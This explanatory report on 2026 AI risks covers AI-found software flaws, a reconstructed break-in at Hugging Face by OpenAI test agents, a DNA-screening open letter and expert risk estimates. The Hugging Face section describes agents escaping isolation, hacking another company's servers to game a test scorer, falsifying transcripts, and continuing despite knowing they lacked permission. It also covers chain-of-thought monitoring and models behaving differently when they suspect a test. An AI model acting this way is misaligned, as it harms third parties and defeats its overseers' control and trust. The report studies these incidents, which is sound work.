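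Some of the reported flaws didn't need fixing. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five reports from Mythos, and only one described a real vulnerability. Garrity also found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious and maintainers only 51.3 percent. Fewer dangerous flaws therefore need repair than the totals suggest, but people have to spend time sorting through the reports to find them.

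A patch protects only the users who install it. Anthropic expects AI to make software much safer eventually, but describes the present as a risky interim period in which flaws are found quickly and fixed slowly. Evidence from open-source projects supports that description. Companies fixing their own code have been faster. Users of Claude Security, for example, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7.

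Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen passwords or keys, so better software would not have stopped many of the thefts in Anthropic's case studies. Defenders can reduce that danger with fairly old methods, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more will vary between organizations. Those without security staff are in the worst position, because they have no programmers to repair their systems and no one to notice a break-in.

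### Altman's "world-shaking" attack

On April 6, Allen and VandeHei (2026) quoted Altman in *Axios AM* as saying that a world-shaking cyberattack that year was "totally possible". In the recorded interview, Axios' *OpenAI's warning*, the phrase "world-shaking" came from Allen, who had heard from AI companies that such an attack could well happen and asked whether Altman agreed. Altman said it was possible, and that avoiding it would take a "tremendous amount of work" by security companies, major platforms and governments. He made a milder prediction of his own, saying he suspected that "significant threats we have to mitigate" would come from cyber within the next year.

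The milder prediction came true within five months. Criminals and state-backed groups were using AI agents against real organizations, and OpenAI had built a model that it considered a Critical danger. Altman was unusually well placed to predict this because he runs OpenAI, which was building the model.

The attacks that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 fell far short of a catastrophe. In Anthropic's leading cases, the harm was mostly stolen data and extortion. One criminal tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for 26 gigabytes of a victim's data. The higher sum is one four-hundredth of the $1 billion in California's definition of a catastrophe. Nobody has published the total damage, which would be much larger than any single ransom. The case closest to the last stage of the pathway involved an energy company. The attackers claimed that they could remotely control the current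 of car chargers in customers' homes, but Anthropic doesn't report that they did so. The July break-in at Hugging Face was serious because no person had ordered it, but it also fell far short of a catastrophe.

Anthropic's cases end in August and cover only its own models, so they don't rule out a larger attack in the autumn. Like Amodei in 2023, Altman gave no probability, so even a year without a world-shaking attack would be weak evidence about whether he was right. He would be clearly wrong only if such an attack was not feasible in 2026, and the public tests don't show whether it was. Astra could break into well-protected software, but in AISI's published simulations nobody was trying to stop the attack or restore the service.

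In September, the day after OpenAI announced Astra's rating, Altman told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". The one-year period he gave for his earlier prediction ends in April 2027.

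## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test unrelated to the company. Nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack it, whereas people chose the targets in the cyber campaigns that Anthropic described. Two investigations published on August 26 reconstruct how the break-in happened. One is a technical report by OpenAI, which the company summarized in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices to prepare it.

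### From a hacking test to Hugging Face's servers

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent receives software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag.

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI had switched off the usual cyber safeguards because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try.

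Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents. It meant to isolate each one from the internet and from the other agents, but both kinds of isolation soon failed. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of July 13.

On July 10, one agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them with the other agents. The next day, agents used exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws to enter the systems that run Hugging Face's services. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in.

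According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and gained full control of at least one. They obtained internal passwords and keys, took a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Agents also altered a private repository and proposed a change to its code, but the change never reached a released product. OpenAI says the activity did not affect its own customers' data.

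The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13. Early on July 12, a large share of them had stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators that METR identified. METR doesn't know why, but thinks some outside process probably ended their runs. The most intense phase of the attack may therefore have ended by luck.

### Who noticed

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

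On July 19, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in its research systems, where agents had gained administrator access to a group of computers. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. They contacted Hugging Face on July 20 and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to its own break-in. This is how OpenAI found out that it was responsible, according to the blogger Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

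OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging unauthorized messages, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On July 4, the agents' heavy traffic crashed an internal service. OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service. It rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7, but the leaders of that response did not realize how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed signs.

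OpenAI also had a monitoring tool that it was not running on these tests. OpenAI's models write out their reasoning before they act, in what researchers call a chain of thought, and a second model can read this text and raise an alarm. OpenAI says the current version of this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### Why the agents attacked

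METR read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test, ExploitGym, was scored. The early explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) in July, was that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass.

Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, which led them to expect a second check on whether they had used the intended flaw. They hoped records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show them how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

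OpenAI's technical report still says the agents were looking for solutions online, although the company's summary says many of them had found the correct flag days earlier. METR's explanation fits the evidence better. Many agents were already confident their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution.

They may often have been right. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from this group. A given unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. If that holds for OpenAI's version, where only 22 percent of the tasks were unsolved, models had already received credit for some tasks that cannot be solved as intended, presumably by getting the flag another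 way.

Many of the agents recognized in their reasoning that they were exceeding their instructions. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Another objected to harming real systems, then went ahead after a different agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go. Some refused, including one that wrote, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not."

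METR itself describes most of the weaknesses in its account. It had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model gave it misleading information. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine and had the right to remove confidential details. Fortune (2026) noted the narrow range of dates, which left out the training in which the behavior developed and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

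### An accident pathway

Nobody in this case wanted to hurt Hugging Face. The path to the break-in began with the agents' goal, which was to get a passing score, while OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could hack. AI researchers call it "reward hacking" when a system pursues the score instead of what its developers intended. In an OpenAI example from a decade ago, a program that was supposed to win a boat race kept collecting the same targets for points without finishing the course.

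Training can strengthen the habit. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place that held the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that agents probed forbidden parts of their surroundings more and more often during a training run that contributed to the research model.

The agents then faced a task they could not complete by acceptable means. They rarely gave up, and OpenAI found that those allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the unauthorized exchange. A person would normally tell someone that the assignment was impossible, but these agents kept looking for other routes, and weak containment let them find some that led to other companies' computers.

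OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the software and instructions that customers normally get. If the agents had acted independently, that reduction would have left about seven attackers instead of 700. But they shared what they found, so one agent with working credentials could still have helped many others get in.

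### Faulty tests and faulty behavior

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar incidents involving Claude models. In three cases, the models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and a separate incident occurred in a test by AISI.

| Incident | How the models reached the internet | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test, July | They broke through the isolation | Attacked Hugging Face and used other outside services |
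| Three Anthropic incidents, reported July 30 | An outside test environment was misconfigured | Gained unauthorized access to real systems |
| AISI's test, reported August 4 | The testers allowed it | Took a series of unauthorized actions |

In the three incidents that Anthropic reported, a correctly configured environment would have kept the models away from real systems. That doesn't excuse what the models did once they were online, but it means part of the problem is easy to fix. AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, so accidental access can't explain the model's unauthorized actions in that case.

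The testers had switched off cyber safeguards in every case, so these incidents are weak evidence of how often the same models would misbehave in ordinary use. A model ordered to attack a practice target might also mistake a real system for part of the exercise. That wouldn't explain what many of the agents at Hugging Face did, since they described the company in their reasoning as outside their task.

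### Whether developers had foreseen it

In 2023 Amodei classed systems that escape human control as a long-term danger, and in June 2026, a month before the break-in, he still listed autonomy last. His company, Anthropic, had already assessed a nearer version of that danger. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They also wrote that Anthropic's scaling policy had so far mainly addressed misuse by people.

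Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) called its first autonomy threat model "Sabotage". In April, Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview and again rated the risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. The pathways it considered included a model copying itself out of the company's control and a model running inside the company without permission for a long time.

The August Risk Report replaces the term "sabotage" with "misalignment in high-stakes settings." The new term covers agents that cause damage while pursuing a test score, as well as models that work against their developer. Axios reported that the risk rating rose from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents. None of the incidents came close to causing the catastrophic harm that the rating concerns, but they were evidence that models would ignore limits and that test environments could fail to contain them.

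OpenAI had even more specific warnings. It had studied reward hacking for years, and ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. The company attributes the break-in to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", meaning impossible tasks, persistent models and agents that led one another astray. It may not have expected this combination in the spring, but by the time it restarted the tests on July 7, its staff had seen agents communicate without permission, reach the internet and take over an internal service.

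### What the companies changed

OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs on July 19 and blocked the test entirely the next day. It reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, but it found another version still in use on July 29. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behavior, for its latest models intended for release. When it published its findings on August 26, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

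OpenAI now requires monitoring the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, an alert like the one on June 27 might have ended the run if staff had classed it as serious enough.

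The monitoring depends on models writing down what they are doing, which they did quite openly in July. At least 20 percent of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in altering the record of their actions to fool the automated scorer, but they didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning. If later models learned to disguise it, the monitoring would be much less useful. OpenAI is therefore also changing its training to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

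According to Axios, Anthropic was not slowing development broadly in August. Mathur reports that by November, when Anthropic announced the delay of its next model, it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and was moving its most sensitive work to more restricted computers. It was also improving its reinforcement learning tasks. OpenAI had traced part of its own trouble to tasks of this kind. Amodei denied that any incident lay behind the delay, so it's hard to call the delay a direct result of the July break-ins.

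Anthropic has also tested its newer models for this behavior. It put them through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, and they could solve most of the scenarios only by breaking out. Help Net Security reports how often the models used passwords or files from outside:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
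| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This is a large improvement, although 3.1 percent is still more than 50 scenarios. The result is also harder to interpret because Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than any other recent Claude model except Fable 5.2, its public version. A model might follow the rules only when it suspects a test, and Anthropic says this suspicion makes behavior in real use harder to predict.

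Suspicion of being tested probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since Opus 5.5 voiced it less often and did almost as well. Knowing about a test also doesn't always make a model behave better: OpenAI's agents knew they were being tested, and their efforts to beat the scorer led them to break into Hugging Face.

### Loss of control or poor security

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and evidence that loss-of-control incidents are now possible. Its technical report describes the break-in as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorization. Three facts support this view. Nobody directed the agents, many continued after recognizing they had no permission, and OpenAI didn't know what they were doing until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

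Others emphasize the ordinary failures. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Better isolation, a faster response in June or fewer passwords exposed online might each have prevented the attack, and all three are ordinary security improvements. The harm was also limited. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

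Poor security explains why the agents could get in and why nobody stopped them sooner, but not why they attacked. An ordinary program with the same access would not have looked for another company's passwords. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the technical report, reports that OpenAI concluded the break-in was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

"Loss of control" is a fair description only if it means a temporary loss, because OpenAI was able to regain control of its agents. Once the company understood what had happened, it shut the research model down within days and locked its parameters away.

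### What would make such an accident catastrophic

The break-in appears to be the kind of conduct that the California statute covers, but it falls far short of the statute's thresholds for casualties and property damage. The most obvious reason is that Hugging Face stores models and datasets, and people's lives don't depend on it from hour to hour as they do on a hospital network or a power grid.

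The agents could have caused such damage by accident. They crashed OpenAI's internal service on July 4 by using it too heavily, and similar traffic could disrupt a more important system. Damage could also spread through a supplier. If the code change at Hugging Face had been harmful and had reached a released product, the company's customers might also have been affected.

A longer attack would also do more harm. The agents' goal ended with the test, and at least one of their main organizers seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face after finding nothing useful there. Agents with a lasting goal would have had a reason to continue. OpenAI could also stop the agents by locking away the model's parameters. Nobody could do that with an open-weight model, or with one that had copied itself to computers outside the company. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon.

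It is still unknown whether the July agents would have done something worse for the same score. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether the agents would have behaved worse under different circumstances. That question was outside the scope of METR's work at OpenAI.

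## The 2026 letter on synthetic DNA and the dispute over how near the danger is

Laboratories often buy their DNA by mail. A scientist sends a company a sequence as a text file, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. An attacker might try to get a pathogen's genetic material the same way, so in early June 2026 the heads of several rival AI companies signed an open letter asking Congress to make suppliers check every order. The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, organized the letter with the nonpartisan Institute for Progress. The full text is in the foundation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). NSCEB (2026), a US commission on biotechnology, counted 69 signatories in the week of publication, and more people signed later.

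The letter is about synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA made to order) and benchtop synthesizers, machines that let a laboratory make its own.

### What screening checks and what it misses

To screen an order, a supplier compares the requested sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It also tries to confirm that the buyer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the material. The supplier needs both checks because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, while a stranger with no institution usually doesn't.

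The signatories also want suppliers to keep records of what they sell. Investigators could then trace a threat to its source even if no single order had looked suspicious, and the risk of being traced might deter some people.

A list works best against threats that biologists already know, because a newly designed sequence could be just as harmful without resembling anything on it. Ram (2026) explains in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that an earlier US standard was due to change on October 13, 2026, to require suppliers to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they don't look like known threats. Eleven days before the deadline, the government still hadn't issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this. Predicting what a sequence does is much harder than looking for a match, and AI tools that design new molecules could make this harder still.

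Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who signed the letter, has pointed out that a buyer could split an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about people altering pathogens by other means, without ordering much DNA. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports both comments from an article in *Science*. Screening can also do little about a state laboratory that makes its own DNA. It is most useful against people working without an institution, the same group that concerns about novice uplift focus on.

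Even good screening would miss some dangerous orders. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, describe what Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organization, hopes to see by 2030. More than 80 percent of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent would recognize sequences of concern in realistic tests. If 80 percent screened, and these caught a dangerous order nine times in ten, a buyer who picked one supplier at random would fail 72 percent of the time. A buyer who tried three would have about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one order through, but also about a 98 percent chance of having at least one flagged. Reporting suspicious orders therefore matters as much as refusing them. Sentinel Bio also wants buyers to remain unsure which suppliers might let an order through, since a buyer who knew could order only from those.

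### Why the letter regulates suppliers and not models

The signatories write that AI systems now outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialties, but they call the evidence about what this means for present threats "genuinely mixed". They claim only a "real possibility" that lack of knowledge will hold attackers back less than it has so far. They add that "support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI", because scientists and governments saw the need for it long before chatbots. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the concern to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis.

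A rule for DNA suppliers works the same way whether the buyer learned from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook. Suppliers also have more information than a safety classifier, because they see the buyer's name, the delivery address and the exact sequence. They can hold an order while someone checks it by phone.

Mandatory screening was also a convenient request for the AI executives, because another industry would pay for it. Their signatures would be stronger evidence that they take the danger seriously if the letter had asked their own companies to do something costly. Some of the companies that would pay also signed, including Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies. Both belong to an industry group that has promoted voluntary screening since 2009, so they already bear much of the cost, and a mandate would impose it on competitors that don't screen.

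The case against a mandate, as Quartz reports it, is that deciding which sequences are dangerous is subjective and that the cost could burden small companies. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) responds to the cost objection by listing several free screening tools, and argues that a uniform standard would make it harder for large companies to bend the rules in their favor. Even with free tools, though, a small supplier would still have to pay someone to investigate flagged orders.

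### The same measure with different dates in mind

Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei compete for the same customers and researchers, so their agreement attracted most of the attention. Sayash Kapoor's signature is more informative because he has spent years arguing that people exaggerate both AI's powers and the danger of an AI catastrophe. Kapoor is a Princeton researcher and a coauthor of *AI Snake Oil* and *AI as Normal Technology*. Nathan Lambert, who writes in favor of open models, also signed, as did Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, a nonprofit that releases them. Another signatory, Ben Brooks, wrote of "unusual bedfellows", according to Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026).

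Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the foundation that helped organize the letter, wrote that he and many others believed the "Mythos moment" for AI and biology was coming soon (post reproduced in the blog *Friday, June 5, 2026*, 2026). He meant a jump in ability like the one that led Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills. The letter contains no such forecast, and Kapoor probably would not have signed it if it had.

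An example with invented numbers shows how Ball and Kapoor can agree on screening. Suppose screening costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of an attack that would do $100 billion in damage. Screening is worth the money if the yearly chance of an attack is above 0.2 percent, so someone who puts the chance at 0.5 percent and someone who puts it at 25 percent should both support it. Now suppose that a ban on releasing strong models would also halve the chance but would cost $10 billion a year. The ban is worth the money only if the chance is above 20 percent, so the same two people would disagree about it. A signature on the letter therefore shows only that a person thinks the danger is large enough to justify a cheap precaution.

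### What governments did next

The first new federal policy after the letter dealt with research, not suppliers. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, who wrote in July that some research, including dangerous gain-of-function work, is too risky to pursue. The policy would require researchers, institutions and funders to assess and report such risks.

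The rules on DNA orders followed on November 5. An executive order had called for them in May 2025, before the letter, and they came 15 months after the deadline. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit whose president signed the letter.) The suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years, and use screening systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has verified. Apart from limited offline use, a benchtop machine must block any job that a verified system hasn't authorized.

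The previous framework, from 2024, also tied screening to research funding, but suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance. NIST will now test them with simulated attacks. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The rules take full effect in October 2027. They don't apply to private laboratories, companies or individuals that take no federal money, so a supplier that sells only to them can still skip screening. A lone attacker would probably be one of these customers. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will choose to screen everyone, since many also sell to federally funded customers. Gronvall notes that the policy covers new benchtop machines but only encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace the old ones. NIST may also lack the money for its new duties.

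Congress could close the largest gap, but by mid-November it had passed neither of the two bills before it. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains that the Senate version, from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening by gene synthesis providers, whoever the customer is. The signatories had asked for a law in the current session, but NTI is now aiming for early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. California also has a bill, but a signatory argues in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that buyers could easily get around a patchwork of state rules.

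Gronvall also objects that US rules don't apply abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet American standards. She describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand.

In October the British government took a different approach and announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. According to the announcement, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will receive £100 million in public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies will contribute mainly computing, model credits, and technical help. Credits cost a company less to provide than their listed price, so the two sums aren't directly comparable.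 The lab is to be an independent nonprofit, but it will depend on the companies for access to their best models.

Vaccines and early detection help against any outbreak, including a natural one. Gronvall wants more money for this work and for hospital preparedness, and calls DNA screening one tool among many. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that Britain will spend another £65 million on biological surveillance and medical countermeasures.

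### The case for slow harm and downstream defenses

Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan gave the most developed argument against expecting sudden catastrophe in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish what a model can do from what people do with it. They argue that a sudden jump in benchmark scores need not cause a sudden change in the world, because organizations need years to test a new technology, change their procedures and train their staff. These steps slow harmful uses as well as useful ones.

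Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by controlling the model, a view they had already stated in the title of a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts unavailable to the model. A model asked to write an email about an unpaid invoice can't determine whether the sender is an accountant or a fraudster, but an email filter can check where the message came from, and a bank can question the payment. They therefore want the main defenses at the points where an attacker has to act on the model's answer. DNA screening is one such defense, so Kapoor's signing of the letter is consistent with his scepticism.

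The trial in which novices with AI models did little better in the laboratory than novices without them supports their argument on biology, but the argument is weaker for attackers who don't need anyone's permission. A hospital that adopts an AI system has to satisfy regulators, doctors and insurers, while the group that used Claude Code for espionage in 2025 only had to open accounts and deceive the model. An attacker can also accept a failure rate that would ruin a business.

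Downstream defenses have bottlenecks too. Researchers synthesized poliovirus in 2002, and suppliers formed their voluntary group in 2009, but in 2026 the United States still had no law requiring every supplier to screen. Open-source maintainers likewise receive reports of software flaws faster than they can fix them. Even slow harm can arrive before the defense against it is ready. Matt Field of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists takes a position between the two camps in an article summarized in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Anyone who wants to make a biological weapon with AI still faces plenty of hurdles, but one expert told Field that without intervention the world would probably be in "a much more risky circumstance" a year later.

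Model safeguards and DNA screening can also work together. If each independently stopped 80 percent of attempts, 4 percent would get past both. The practical dispute is over how much money to spend on each and how much inconvenience to accept.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI. He said they were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", which lobbyists were using to argue for laws that would damage open-source developers. OpenAI can afford a license that costs millions of dollars, but a university or a start-up might be shut out. Warnings can also work as advertising, since calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound impressive.

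This is a good reason to distrust claims that only a company can check, such as Amodei's private briefing on biology in 2023, but it doesn't show that the claims are false. Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing Mythos Preview as a powerful hacking tool, but the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and confirmed its skill at attacking undefended networks. The June letter also fits Ng's theory poorly, because screening DNA orders does nothing to keep a competitor's model off the market. The theory works better for proposals to license models or restrict open ones, and for those proposals the companies should have to produce evidence that outsiders can examine.

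Another complaint is that talk of future catastrophe distracts from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination by automated systems. *Nature* made this complaint in a 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

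That answers the claim about public opinion but not the one about legislators, who have limited time. If a committee spends a month on bioweapons, it can't spend that month on biased hiring software. The DNA screening proposal would take relatively little time because it is narrow and has support from both parties. Amodei's larger program of outside testing and government power to block releases would take much more.

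### Attackers who chose other weapons

Biological agents account for only 0.02 percent of all historical terrorist attacks, according to a study in The American Journal of Emergency Medicine cited in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Sceptics conclude that terrorists prefer guns and explosives, which are easier to get and more predictable, and that a chatbot won't change that preference.

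One reply is that attackers may have avoided biological weapons because they were too hard to make. If so, the figure shows how well the obstacles worked in the past, but is weak evidence about a world in which AI has removed some of them. The best-known American case, the 2001 anthrax letters that killed five people, is at least compatible with this. The FBI attributed the letters to a microbiologist from the Army's biodefense laboratory, who already had the training.

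The obstacles can't fully explain why such attacks are so rare. Many thousands of people have had the necessary training for decades, and hardly any have used it to kill. This suggests, as thezvi argues, that few capable people want to carry out such an attack. But AI could increase the number of attackers by making many more people capable.

The figure is also a share of attacks, not deaths, and a single successful release of a contagious pathogen could kill more people than all the other attacks in the record combined. The historical share is therefore a poor guide to how much to spend on preventing a pandemic, even though it is a good reason to expect the next terrorist attack to be conventional.

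### Two attempts to put numbers on the risk

Axios supported its account of leaders' private fears with a 12 percent figure from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the group thought. According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), 272 participants from 37 countries answered in three rounds in late 2025.

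MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* shows how likely participants thought each level of harm was from each of 24 risks "over the next 5 years (2025-2030)" if companies and governments carried on as usual. For each risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and the researchers averaged the results. On average, participants gave the category that includes AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm a 21 percent chance of causing a catastrophe on the current course, as Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reports, and a 12 percent chance if people took practical steps to reduce the risk.

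For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist estimated 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

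| | MIT FutureTech and Queensland | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 272 AI experts | 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters |
| Event | Catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks or mass harm | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths |
| Period | 2025 to 2030 | One year |
| Type of average | Mean | Median |
| Estimate | 21%, or 12% with mitigations | 0.3%, or 1.5% with a more capable AI |

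The two results are closer than they look, because a risk of 1.5 percent a year adds up to about 7 percent over five years. The MIT figure also covers costly cyberattacks that kill nobody, so it should be the higher of the two.

A mean can also hide disagreement. If 80 percent of a panel answered 2 percent and the rest answered 52 percent, the mean would be 12 percent, although no one gave an answer close to that. The form may also have pushed the estimates up, because people who have to divide 100 points among five boxes tend to put something in each. The other answers give some reason to suspect this, since participants gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030 on the current course. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85 percent. The categories overlap, so the answers don't imply a figure that high, but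 probably few participants checked whether their 24 answers were consistent. The panel also covered every area of AI risk, from finance to national security, so many of its members had no special knowledge of weapons.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had more relevant expertise, but the weak point of its higher estimate is that it depended on AI matching virologists on a test. Most participants expected that only after 2030, yet when the institute and SecureBio ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by the spring of 2025. Taken literally, the specialists' estimate was therefore 1.5 percent from then on. But that summer's laboratory trial, which included o3, found no clear benefit from the models. The specialists had presumably expected such a test score to mean more practical help than it did. Their 1.5 percent estimate was probably too high for the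 models of 2025, and it doesn't necessarily apply to those of 2026.

The participants' median estimate fell back to 0.4 percent when they assumed that the law required DNA screening and that developers kept their models closed and protected them against jailbreaks. Nobody has fully tried these policies, but the estimate suggests that the specialists considered the added danger largely preventable, provided that capable models stay closed.

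### When a downloadable model catches up

The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity. If that holds for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, 2026, an open model with similar hacking skills should have appeared between early August and early November. The developer of an open model can't screen requests, ban users or withdraw copies.

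A restriction on a closed model therefore gives defenders only a few extra months. After that, the restriction is harder to justify to legitimate users, who still have requests blocked while attackers use something else.

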